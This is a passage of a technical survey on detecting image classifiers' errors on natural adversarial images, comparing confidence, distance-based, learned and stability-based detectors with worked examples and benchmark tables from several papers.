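
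### Judging an image by the classifier's answer

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose to settle the dispute by asking only whether the classifier is right. If f(x) is the label the classifier gives image x, and y is the true class, the correct decision z is

z = +1 (accept) if f(x) = y, and −1 (reject) otherwise

An unknown object always gets −1, while an image of a known class, whatever the conditions, gets +1 if the classifier is right and −1 if it is wrong. The garter snake image should therefore be accepted if the classifier recognises the snake and rejected if it labels it "stone wall".

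This rule combines error detection and unknown-class detection and drops change detection. Averly and Chao show that the older positions are special cases of it. Accepting every image in changed conditions would be correct if the classifier labeled them all correctly, and rejecting every one would be correct if it labeled them all incorrectly. Real classifiers fall in between, so the first policy accepts some wrong labels and the second rejects some correct ones. This rule is the most sensible of the definitions for a user who has to act on individual labels. It is less useful to someone who wants an early warning that a camera has become dirty, even if the labels are still right.

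Averly and Chao applied the MSP to ImageNet-A, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images from the same 200 classes. They report each network's accuracy and the share of images it accepted. The last column, calculated from those two figures, shows the smallest possible share of each network's errors that were accepted. It assumes that every correct prediction was accepted, so only the remaining accepted images were errors. All figures are percentages.

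| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Images accepted | Errors accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 22.8 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 50.1 | 89.7 | 79.4 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 70.7 | 91.2 | 70.0 |

The ResNet-50 misclassified every image, but the MSP rejected fewer than one in five. The largest CLIP model was much safer to use, mainly because it made fewer errors. The MSP still failed to reject at least 70% of those errors.

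The ResNet-50 rejected stranger-looking images more often. At the same threshold, it rejected 34.3% of sketches and 28.4% of the images in ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in other styles. It correctly labelled 24.1% of the sketches and 36.2% of the ImageNet-R images. ImageNet-A had the lowest rejection rate of the three sets, even though the model mislabelled every image in it.

Averly and Chao compared the MSP, the largest logit, the energy score, GradNorm (which uses gradients and the penultimate layer) and ViM. ViM is the closest of these to a distance-based score, and they describe it as working similarly to the Mahalanobis score. On ordinary ImageNet images, the MSP let through the smallest share of errors with every network they tested. It was also generally the best at separating right from wrong labels on the four sets with changed conditions, including ImageNet-A. No score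 was consistently best for unknown classes.

They also found that more accurate classifiers made errors easier to detect, but for changed conditions their measure produces part of this pattern by itself. They used the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of accepted predictions that are right) with recall R (the share of right predictions that the detector accepts):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

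A detector that accepts every prediction has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the classifier's accuracy. With the ImageNet-A accuracies in the table, it would have an F1 of 0.37 for the smallest CLIP model and 0.83 for the largest, without detecting any errors.

The trend on ordinary images is better evidence because it is based on the share of errors accepted, which does not automatically change with accuracy. Even on these images, a ResNet-50 with a newer training recipe was more accurate than many other networks but worse at detecting its own errors. Averly and Chao suspect that some training techniques make networks overconfident.

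### Distance and confidence on failure-detection benchmarks

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) make the broadest comparison of confidence with distance in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They object that much of the research that claims to detect a classifier's failures tests something else. A standard OOD benchmark treats every image of a known class as one that should be accepted, even if the classifier has misclassified it. A score therefore gets credit for assigning high confidence to a misclassified bus.

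They also avoid AUROC as the main measure, because it ignores how many errors the classifier makes. A method that changes the training could make the classifier worse, add many obvious errors and get a higher AUROC for detecting them. Their alternative is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where risk is the error rate among accepted predictions and coverage is the share of predictions accepted. Apart from a small interpolation step, one can compute it by ranking N predictions from most to least trusted and averaging the error rate over all possible cut-offs:

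AURC = (1/N) Σₖ (errors among the k most trusted) / k

Suppose a classifier makes four predictions, one of them wrong. If the wrong one is the least trusted, the error rates at the four cut-offs are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average to an AURC of 0.06. If it is the most trusted, the error rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.52. A lower AURC is better, and either fewer errors or a better ranking reduces it.

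Jaeger and colleagues used six main datasets: camera-trap photos of animals (iWildCam), tissue slides (CAMELYON), ImageNet classes grouped into broader ones (BREEDS), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers (SVHN). To test changed conditions, they added corrupted images and new kinds of known classes, such as an ape species missing from a training set that included other apes. To test unknown classes, they held out some classes from training or took images from another dataset. The scores included the MSP, the largest logit, the entropy of the probabilities, several scores that average over versions of the network with some units randomly switched off, and three learned error detectors.

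The only distance-based score was the Mahalanobis score, used with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The table compares it with the MSP on the same type of network, with AURC in per cent.

| Known classes | Test | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS | ordinary images | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary images | 1.42 | 2.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary images | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| BREEDS | new kinds of known classes | 10.5 | 15.9 |
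| CIFAR-100, grouped | new kinds of known classes | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | corrupted images | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | unknown classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers as unknown | 45.6 | 47.0 |
| SVHN | digits held out of training | 14.7 | 12.4 |

The MSP had a lower AURC than the Mahalanobis score on all six sets of ordinary images and on all six tests with changed conditions. The Mahalanobis score did better on most of the tests with unknown classes, usually by a small margin. AURC is high in those tests because every unknown image counts as an error, so even a perfect ranking leaves many errors at high coverage.

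The results for new kinds of known classes are the most relevant to natural adversarial images, because both involve familiar classes with an unfamiliar appearance. On the grouped CIFAR-100 classes, the Mahalanobis score more than doubled the average error rate among accepted predictions. A likely reason is that a distance-based score penalises an unfamiliar kind of ape whether or not the classifier correctly labels it an ape. The score would then reject correct labels and keep wrong ones for images that land near a class mean. AURC doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the increase.

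The iWildCam results deserve less weight because the paper reports two different AURCs for the MSP on ordinary iWildCam images, both with a vision transformer. The figure is 8.6% in the main results and 17.7% in a separate analysis of rounding. The Mahalanobis score's 18.8% is much worse than the first figure but only slightly worse than the second.

Rounding can change which score detects errors best. When a network assigns a label a probability very close to 1, the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. Many predictions then tie, and the MSP can no longer rank them. Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit arithmetic to avoid this. On BREEDS, 32-bit arithmetic would have raised the MSP's AURC from 0.19% to 0.46%, almost the same as the Mahalanobis score's 0.47%. On CIFAR-10, the MSP's AURC would have risen from 0.10% to 0.35%, making the Mahalanobis score, at 0.15%, look clearly better.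 Rounding may therefore explain some earlier results in which other scores beat the MSP, more than their use of feature spaces does.

None of the published methods that Jaeger and colleagues evaluated beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of tests. This is strong evidence against replacing confidence with the Mahalanobis score as a general error detector. But they did not test scores based on individual neighbours, and their datasets do not include ImageNet-A.

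*TrustLoRA* (2025) describes later results that are consistent with this. Zhu and colleagues found that popular OOD methods made it harder to detect errors on ordinary test images. Cen and colleagues found that the uncertainty scores of misclassified images are distributed almost like those of images from unknown classes, rather than like those of correctly classified images. In response, they proposed an improved k-th-neighbour score.

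The way researchers tune OOD detectors can explain both findings, which may seem to conflict because a detector that rejects unknown objects should also reject errors that score like them. Standard OOD benchmarks penalise a detector for rejecting misclassified images from known classes, so tuning on these benchmarks favours accepting errors. An experiment by Averly and Chao supports this explanation. When they set the threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions instead of 95% of all images from known classes, every score wrongly accepted fewer unknown objects. The MSP improved most and matched the more advanced scores.

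### Calibration and accuracy at reduced response rates

A classifier's confidence on natural adversarial images can also be too high overall, or no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues measured both problems on ImageNet-A in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*.

A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 60% of its predictions with a confidence of 60% are correct. The ℓ2 calibration error measures the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. If a share s_b of the images falls in confidence group b, with average confidence c_b and accuracy a_b, it is

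E = √( Σ_b s_b (a_b − c_b)² )

Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 10% on 60 of 100 images, and a confidence of 0.4 and an accuracy of 5% on the other 40. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.7 and 0.35. The calibration error is their average, weighted by the number of images, which is 0.56.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested ResNets and related networks on ImageNet-A and found calibration errors between roughly 30% and 65%. The networks labeled so few of the images correctly that their calibration error was close to their typical confidence. They were therefore far too confident, but they were not almost certain of every wrong answer, which is consistent with how the images were selected.

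Poor calibration alone does not prevent error detection. Halving every confidence would reduce the calibration error on ImageNet-A but leave the order of the images unchanged, so a detector that also halved its threshold would reject the same ones. Jaeger and colleagues stress that calibration and ranking are separate requirements, and that rejecting errors requires only a good ranking.

The response rate accuracy curve measures how well the MSP ranks images. The classifier answers only for the images with the highest MSP and abstains on the rest. At a response rate of 10%, for example, the curve shows its accuracy on the most confident tenth of the images. The area under the curve (AURRA) is the average accuracy over all response rates. It is essentially 1 minus the AURC, so higher is better.

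A ResNeXt-101 labels 5.85% of ImageNet-A correctly. Its accuracy stayed below about 25% at every response rate, so even its most confident predictions were mostly wrong. If its confidence ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one, accuracy would be 100% at a response rate of 5% and 58.5% at 10%.

The AURRA values of the tested networks were all below about 20%, but this figure needs a reference point. If a network's accuracy is a, random ranking gives an AURRA of about a, and perfect ranking gives about

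a + a ln(1/a)

For the ResNeXt-101, these limits are 5.85% and 22.5%. An AURRA below 20% would therefore be poor for an accurate classifier but can be fairly good for one that gets nearly everything wrong. The low value mostly reflects the network's low accuracy. The response rate accuracy curve is better evidence of poor ranking, because it shows how accurate the network is when it answers only its most confident cases.

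### An example with 1,000 predictions

None of these benchmarks separates errors by their position in feature space. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. A classifier makes 1,000 predictions, of which 60 are wrong. A distance-based detector rejects 5% of the correct predictions, 90% of the errors that lie between class regions, and 5% of the errors that lie inside the region of a wrong class. The last rate equals the rate for correct predictions because the features of such an error resemble those of a typical member of the wrong class.

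The detector accepts 893 of the 940 correct predictions. If 40 errors lie between regions and 20 lie inside a wrong region, it also accepts 4 of the 40 and 19 of the 20. If 20 errors lie between regions and 40 lie inside a wrong region, it accepts 2 of the 20 and 38 of the 40. The table also includes the case where every error lies inside a wrong region.

| Errors between regions | Errors inside a wrong region | Errors accepted | All predictions accepted | Error rate among accepted |
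|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 23 | 916 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 933 | 4.3% |
| 0 | 60 | 57 | 950 | 6.0% |

In all three cases, the classifier is 94% accurate and the detector uses the same rules. The detector cuts the 6% error rate by more than half in the first case, by less than a third in the second and not at all in the third. Lowering the threshold would not help in the third case, because the detector would reject correct predictions at the same rate as errors.

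A good average on ordinary test images can hide this weakness, because the average depends on the mix of errors in the test. If only 3 of the 60 errors lay inside a wrong region, the detector would catch about 51 of the 60 and look excellent, but it would still be useless for those three. Natural adversarial images could make up a larger share of the errors once the classifier is in use than in the test.

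Two detectors can have the same error rate on the test but different error rates afterwards. Suppose a second detector also rejects 5% of correct predictions but catches 37 of every 60 errors, whether they fall between regions or inside them. With 40 errors between regions and 20 inside, both detectors miss 23 errors and have an error rate of 2.5%. With 20 between regions and 40 inside, the second detector's error rate stays at 2.5%, while the distance-based detector's rises to 4.3%. The second detector would need information that the features in that layer don't contain, which is one reason to use learned error detectors.

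In use, the number of rejections does not show what share of errors lie between regions and what share lie inside a wrong one. In the example, the distance-based detector rejects 84 predictions when most errors lie between regions and 67 when most lie inside a wrong one. Someone who monitored only the rejection rate would see it fall as more errors went undetected.

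## Ways to detect errors that strengthen or avoid clustering

A score that uses only an image's position in one feature space cannot detect an error deep inside the region of a wrong class. Some methods change the training so that the clusters are tighter and better separated. Others keep the network as it is and look for signs of error besides distance, either by training a second classifier on examples of errors or by checking whether the prediction changes when the image changes slightly. Still others start from a network trained on broader data. Researchers have tested only some of these methods on natural adversarial images.

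### Training the clusters in

OpenMax measures distances between logits, although its network was trained only to give the right class a high probability. In *Class Anchor Clustering*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues argue that cross-entropy does not guarantee the clusters that such a method needs. Many different lists of logits give the same softmax probabilities. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 and logits of 104, 101 and 100 both give the first class a probability of 0.94, so the loss is the same for both, though the two points are 173 units apart.

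This argument shows only that clusters need not form. The logits are a linear function of the penultimate features, so if all the features of a class collapse to one point, its logits do too. Papyan and colleagues observed such a collapse with cross-entropy after long training. But clusters can be loose in practice. Miller and colleagues plot the logits of a network trained on trains, buses and bicycles, and the three clusters are so spread out that the logits of bears and possums are hard to tell apart from them.

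Their remedy gives each class a fixed centre, or anchor, before training starts. The centre of class j lies on the j-th coordinate axis of the logit space, at a distance of 10 from the origin. If dⱼ is the distance from an image's logits to that centre and y is the correct class, the loss is

L = log(1 + Σ exp(d_y − dⱼ)) + λd_y

where the sum runs over the wrong classes and λ is 0.1. The first term is small if the correct centre is much closer than the others. The second is small only if the image is close to the correct centre in absolute terms.

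Suppose class A has its centre at (10, 0) and class B has its centre at (0, 10). The first term is about 0.00001 both for an image of A at (9, 1) and for one at (30, 0). The second term is 0.14 for the nearer image and 2.0 for the farther one, so the second term pulls the farther image towards A's centre.

After training, the method moves each centre to the average of the correctly classified training images. It then computes a rejection score for every class:

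γⱼ = dⱼ · (1 − exp(−dⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ))

The prediction is the class with the lowest score, and the method rejects the image if that score is above a threshold. The score does not always rise with distance from the centres, although Miller and colleagues say that more distant images are more likely to be rejected. The score is a product, so it is close to zero if either factor is. In the example, an image at (8, 2) is 2.8 units from the centre of A and has a score of 0.0006. An image at (40, 0) is 30 units away but has a score of 0.0004, so the method treats it as more reliable. Like the Trust Score, this score depends heavily on how much closer one class is than the others.

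The method still detected unknown classes better than the MSP and OpenMax did. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, its AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.577 for the MSP and 0.576 for OpenMax. On CIFAR-10, with six known classes, the AUROCs were 0.801, 0.677 and 0.695, respectively. Accuracy on the known classes was about the same as with cross-entropy.

Tighter clusters explain only part of this gain. In a separate comparison on TinyImageNet, a loss that compares distances but has no term pulling images to their centre gave an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.772 for the full loss. The baseline figures also appear to come from earlier papers, so differences in training may explain some of the remaining gap.

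Miller and colleagues also measured how much known and unknown test images overlap in their distance to the nearest centre, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical distributions). Their clustering loss reduced the overlap from 0.414 to 0.324 on handwritten digits, but only from 0.984 to 0.913 on the harder TinyImageNet dataset.

### Whether tight clusters help a misread image

These tests count every image of a known class as one to accept, even if the network misclassifies it. Another test comes closer to error detection by measuring the share of known images that the method both accepts and labels correctly. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and part of CIFAR-100 as the unknown, at a threshold that accepts 10% of the unknown images, the method scored 73.8%, compared with 51.4% for the MSP. It keeps more of the correct predictions, but the figure does not measure how many wrong labels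 it also accepts.

Shrinking the clusters improves the ranking only if correctly classified images move closer to their cluster centres than misread ones do. If training halved the distance of every test image to the centre of its predicted class, the images would stay in the same order and the AUROC would not change. An improvement is plausible for errors that lie between clusters, because smaller clusters leave more empty space around them.

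It does not help detect an error inside the wrong region. In the two-class example, an image of class A with logits (0.5, 9.5) has a rejection score of about 0.000002 for class B, the same as a real member of B at that point. Tight clusters could produce more such errors, because a network that pulls everything resembling B towards the centre of B will also pull in images it mistakes for B. In the extreme case that Hui and colleagues call weak test collapse, every error would look like a perfect example of the wrong class.

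Strong clustering may also discard useful detail. Class Anchor Clustering had an AUROC of 0.877 when the known classes were the four kinds of vehicle in CIFAR-10 and the unknown images showed animals. A rival method that also trains the network to reconstruct its input reached 0.928. Miller and colleagues suggest that four classes give their network too little data to learn features that separate unknown objects from known ones.

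Their experiments used at most 50 known classes and no natural adversarial images, so this remedy is untested on misclassified photographs of known classes. If those photographs fall deep inside a wrong cluster, there is little geometric reason to expect it to help much.

### Learning what errors look like

A learned error detector is a second classifier that takes the first one's internal values as input and predicts whether its label is wrong. Gorbett and Blanchard (2020), in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, used a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin between two groups. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, its inputs were the 2,048 penultimate features h and the softmax probabilities sorted from largest to smallest, p↓. The detector computes

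s = v · h + u · p↓ + c

and flags the prediction as wrong if s is positive. Training sets the weights v and u and the constant c. Sorting the probabilities removes the class names, so the detector can use the size of the top probability or its lead over the second, whatever the classes are.

This formula does not require classes to cluster. Errors scattered over many regions can still be detectable if they share some tendency, such as weaker activation of certain features. The detector cannot separate a misclassified image from a correctly classified one with exactly the same features, but real images rarely match so closely, and even differences that barely affect distance may be enough to tell them apart.

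The table gives AUROCs for the ResNet-50. (The published table seems to have swapped the detector's AUROC and AUPR headings. The figures here follow the abstract, which gives 0.941 as the AUROC for all kinds together.)

| Images to reject | MSP | Linear detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images, misclassified | 0.853 | 0.898 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.908 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.656 | 0.897 |
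| Scenes from SUN | 0.830 | 0.983 |
| Corrupted images, misclassified | 0.927 | 1.000 |
| All kinds together, including perturbed | 0.881 | 0.941 |

The MSP's result on ImageNet-A looks surprisingly good, given that Averly and Chao found that it accepted 81.5% of the set with a ResNet-50. One reason is that Gorbett and Blanchard compare the errors only with correct predictions, which tend to have higher confidence than ordinary images in general. The AUROC also covers thresholds that few users would choose. At the threshold that caught 95% of the ImageNet-A images, the MSP also rejected 42.3% of the correct predictions.

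The corresponding figure for the linear detector is 5.2%, which would be an excellent result. It deserves some caution, because the same column gives 3.5% for ImageNet-O. That error rate requires an AUROC of at least 0.917, but the reported AUROC is 0.897.

A larger concern is that the detector may have learned to tell two image collections apart rather than to detect errors. Gorbett and Blanchard used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the images into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The detector tested on ImageNet-A had therefore trained on thousands of other ImageNet-A images. The correct predictions all came from ImageNet's validation set, while the ImageNet-A photographs came from other websites. Differences in resolution, framing or subject could help the detector separate the two.

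Another of their experiments shows how easily this can happen. A linear detector separated ordinary CIFAR-10 errors from images of unknown CIFAR-100 classes with an AUROC of 1.0, while the MSP's AUROC was only 0.522. The network is wrong about every image in both groups, so the detector must have detected something other than error.

In a control using only corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the detector separated those the network labelled correctly from those it misclassified, with an AUROC of 0.956. Corruption alone cannot explain that result. A similar control for ImageNet-A could use the photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues collected from the same websites but discarded because a ResNet-50 classified them correctly. If the detector accepted those and still rejected ImageNet-A, the case that it detects errors would be much stronger.

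The best evidence that features contain information missing from the MSP comes from very confident predictions. When Gorbett and Blanchard kept only CIFAR-10 predictions with an MSP above 0.99999, the MSP had an AUROC of 0.513 and the linear detector had 0.922. The errors included misclassified, perturbed, corrupted and unknown images, so the result does not show how well the detector would do on confident natural errors alone. Across all ordinary CIFAR-10 errors, the detector was only slightly better than the MSP, at 0.939 compared with 0.930. On TinyImageNet it was slightly worse, at 0.847 compared with 0.860.

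*Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (Aigrain and Detyniecki, 2019) presents Introspection-Net, a small three-layer neural network that takes only a classifier's logits as input. It is trained to output 1 if the classifier's prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level, which can be informative. In a network for handwritten digits, the highest logit averaged 16.5 for correctly classified images and between 3.4 and 10.8 for three kinds of perturbed image.

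Introspection-Net was close to perfect on random noise and on images from unrelated datasets. On CIFAR-10 images perturbed in many small steps, it had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.144 for the MSP and 0.561 for the Trust Score. When Aigrain and Detyniecki caused errors by covering part of a picture with a black square, its AUROC was only 0.698, compared with 0.676 for the MSP and 0.658 for the Trust Score. These errors are the most like natural ones in the experiment, and neither the distance-based Trust Score nor the learned Introspection-Net detected them much better than simple confidence did.

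### Errors missing from the detector's training data

A learned detector is useful in practice only if it also catches kinds of error it wasn't trained on. Aigrain and Detyniecki trained Introspection-Net on 700 examples of every kind of error in the test, and they list the need for these examples as one of its main drawbacks.

Gorbett and Blanchard trained the linear detector on three kinds of error and tested it on a fourth, unseen kind, but only on CIFAR-10. The table compares the resulting AUROCs with their main CIFAR-10 results.

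| Kind of error | MSP | Detector trained on this kind | Detector trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary misclassified images | 0.930 | 0.939 | 0.863 |
| One-step perturbed images | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.822 |
| House numbers (unknown classes) | 0.954 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Corrupted images | 0.945 | 0.982 | 0.952 |

The detector still did very well on house numbers, which look nothing like the ten known classes. On corrupted images, its lead over the MSP almost disappeared. On ordinary errors, it fell well below the MSP, so training on the other kinds of examples did little to help it detect natural mistakes. The paper also gives 0.999 instead of 0.980 for a detector trained on the perturbed images, so the setups may differ slightly, but the difference is too small to affect these conclusions.

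Gorbett and Blanchard did not hold out ImageNet-A in this way, so their AUROC of 0.940 applies to a known collection of natural adversarial images. The CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that a new collection would be harder.

### From perturbed images to natural ones

Perturbed images would be convenient for training a detector because anyone can make as many as they need. Agarwal, Ratha and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Robustness Connection Between Artificial and Natural Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a detector trained on them also catches natural adversarial images. They started with five image networks pretrained on ImageNet, froze the early layers of each, and retrained the later ones to classify images as "clean" or "adversarial". These detectors used the images themselves as input, not the features of the classifier under attack.

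Agarwal and colleagues took 3,000 clean photographs from the ImageNet validation set and made 3,000 altered versions of them with each of six methods. They also took 3,000 images each from ImageNet-A and ImageNet-A-Plus, a reframed version of ImageNet-A. They used half of each group for training and half for testing.

The next table shows how well detectors trained on altered images separated ImageNet-A from the clean photographs. FGSM perturbs the pixels in one step and PGD in many, while DeepFool looks for the smallest change that changes the predicted label. The means are over the AUROCs of the five networks.

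| Training images | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.553 | 0.712 | 0.623 |
| FGSM | 0.594 | 0.759 | 0.697 |
| PGD | 0.555 | 0.757 | 0.689 |
| Image's own noise added | 0.676 | 0.888 | 0.747 |
| Image's own noise subtracted | 0.711 | 0.823 | 0.762 |
| Colours shifted | 0.317 | 0.713 | 0.517 |

The signal carries over only weakly from perturbed images to natural adversarial images. Detectors trained directly on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-A-Plus were right about natural adversarial images 90.1% of the time. Transfer in the other direction was even weaker. Detectors trained on ImageNet-A separated the three kinds of perturbed images from clean ones with AUROCs between 0.519 and 0.638.

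Even the weak transfer may have little to do with errors. The clean photographs and the ImageNet-A photographs again come from different sources, and the detectors that transferred best were trained on images with altered fine detail. The method makes these images by filtering a picture, treating the difference between the original and filtered versions as noise, and adding or subtracting that noise. With a smoothing filter, adding the noise sharpens the picture and subtracting it blurs it. A detector trained to notice such changes could pick out ImageNet-A photographs because they are sharper, softer or differently compressed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest instead that the altered images and the ImageNet-A photographs both exploit natural image statistics. Their data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because they include no ordinary photographs from the websites that supplied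 ImageNet-A.

AUROCs are far higher for transfer between the two natural sets, from 0.908 to 0.977. But ImageNet-A-Plus consists of crops from ImageNet-A, so a test image may show the same object as a training image. These AUROCs are therefore weak evidence of transfer to natural adversarial images from a new source.

Weak transfer is also to be expected when a detector has learned to recognise traces of a perturbation, because an unaltered photograph contains none.

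### Testing stability instead of position

A different kind of check makes a small change to the image that should not affect its class, such as a mirror flip, and compares the two predictions. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, observed that outputs tend to stay the same for correctly classified images and to vary more for misclassified ones. If F(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x and t(x) is the changed image, their score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ:

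D = Σ_c F_c(x) log(F_c(x) / F_c(t(x)))

Suppose two images both have class probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. After a flip, the first has 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and the second has 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. Both original images have an MSP of 0.80, but D is about 0.01 for the first and 0.54 for the second, so the method would reject the second.

A network trained on flipped images can still fail this test, because such training rewards the correct label for each version separately and does not require the two outputs to match. Bahat and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with and without flips and found no meaningful difference in how well the score detected errors.

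For natural errors, they also trained a small neural network on the logits of the original image and of five changed versions: flipped, converted to greyscale, slightly blurred, with altered contrast, and with an altered brightness curve. The table shows AUROCs for detecting misclassified test images, including those for a distance-based score by Mandelbaum and Weinshall that uses the classifier's internal activations. The "adapted" classifiers had extra training with perturbed images, which improves that score.

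| Dataset and classifier | MSP | Distance-based | Stability score | Trained on changed versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, standard | 0.806 | 0.786 | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| STL-10, adapted | 0.813 | 0.866 | 0.801 | 0.868 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 0.834 | 0.782 | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-100, adapted | 0.842 | 0.858 | 0.825 | 0.869 |
| ImageNet, standard | 0.842 | – | 0.852 | 0.875 |

The plain stability score is hardly better than the MSP, and it is worse on the adapted classifiers. The trained version does best in every case, but it learned from labelled examples of the classifier's errors, including a fifth of the ImageNet validation set. The comparison includes no detector trained on the original logits alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from testing stability.

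With standard classifiers, the distance-based score was worse than the MSP on both datasets, as in the failure-detection benchmarks of Jaeger and colleagues. But it clearly beat the MSP and nearly matched the best detector when the classifiers were trained in a way that suited it. Changes in training can therefore make distance useful for detecting ordinary errors on known classes, which the experiments with Class Anchor Clustering did not test.

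Perturbed images were much easier to detect than natural errors. On ImageNet, flipping the image was enough to detect one strong attack with an AUROC of 0.966, probably because the perturbation is tuned to the exact pixels and loses much of its effect when they move. *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* (Drenkow, 2022) applies a related idea to features, checking whether a network's activations remain consistent under random projections. Detecting perturbed images well is weak evidence that a method will detect natural errors, which contain no such fragile pattern.

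Bahat and colleagues did not test natural adversarial images, but earlier findings suggest that their score might miss errors deep inside a wrong region. If a small change to the picture moves its features only slightly, the score mainly measures how close the image lies to a boundary. A larger change can expose these errors. In the earlier calculation with an object that fills a tenth of the picture, the first coordinate is 3.6, close to the wrong class mean at 4. Zooming in by 5%, as Bahat and colleagues did in one experiment with perturbed images, lowers it only to 3.56. Zooming in threefold on the object lowers it to 0.4, next to the correct class, which would change the prediction.

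This test runs the network again on a cropped version of the image, which provides information that a score based on one set of features lacks. Even if two images have identical features, the network can respond differently to their crops. However, a strong crop also changes many correct predictions, for example by cutting off part of a bus.

ImageNet-A is an awkward test for this method because of how it was built. Its filter tested ten crops of every photograph, which removed many images that the classifier gets right on some crops and wrong on others. Images whose prediction switches from one wrong label to another could remain. A stability score could catch those, but nobody knows what share of the set they make up.

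### Features learned from broader data

Broad training helps most by preventing errors. The strongest models trained on images and text now label more than 90% of ImageNet-A correctly, which leaves far fewer mistakes to detect. The remaining mistakes may not be any easier to detect.

Averly and Chao's results for the MSP on ImageNet-A allow a rough comparison of the two effects. The first column of figures below is the error rate (%) without a detector. The second is the lowest possible error rate (%) among the predictions that the MSP accepted, assuming it rejected no correct ones.

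| Network | All predictions | Accepted predictions, at least |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 77.2 | 74.5 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 49.9 | 44.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 29.3 | 22.5 |

Replacing the standard ResNet-50 with the largest CLIP model lowered the error rate by about 71 points, and adding the detector to that CLIP model lowered it by at most 7 more. A user can therefore gain much more from a better classifier than from this confidence threshold. The results don't show whether a detector based on distances between CLIP features would do better.

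Recent results on detecting unknown classes with self-supervised features, which a network learns without labels, are mixed and can depend on the scoring formula. In the 2025 comparison on NINCO, the original Mahalanobis score wrongly accepted a smaller share of unknown images with DINOv2 than its average across all the networks, by about 4 percentage points. The relative version wrongly accepted a larger share than its average, by about 15 points. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, these features also failed to reveal most new classes within a single visual domain.

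These findings support Li and colleagues' claim that scale does not remove the mismatch between being far away and being new. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, practical scores could not fully use the information that their oracle, trained on the unknown images, extracted from the features.

Accuracy on ImageNet-A does not contradict this. A classifier only has to put a garter snake on the correct side of the boundaries between known classes, and broad training makes that easier. If an animal belongs to none of those classes, no side is correct, however good the features are. Adding its class to the possible answers can help, but only for classes someone thought to include.

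The oracle's success suggests combining broad features with a detector that could learn the informative directions from a few examples. *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks* tests this on altered images by training a linear classifier on features from SimCLR, a self-supervised network. On images of house numbers, five pairs of clean and perturbed images were enough to exceed 85% detection accuracy. On ImageNet, with 25 examples of each of eight attacks, the classifier identified the attack correctly more than 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The method also worked well on kinds of attack missing from its training data. Natural adversarial images would be harder to detect because they have no unaltered originals to pair with and no shared alteration for the detector to learn.
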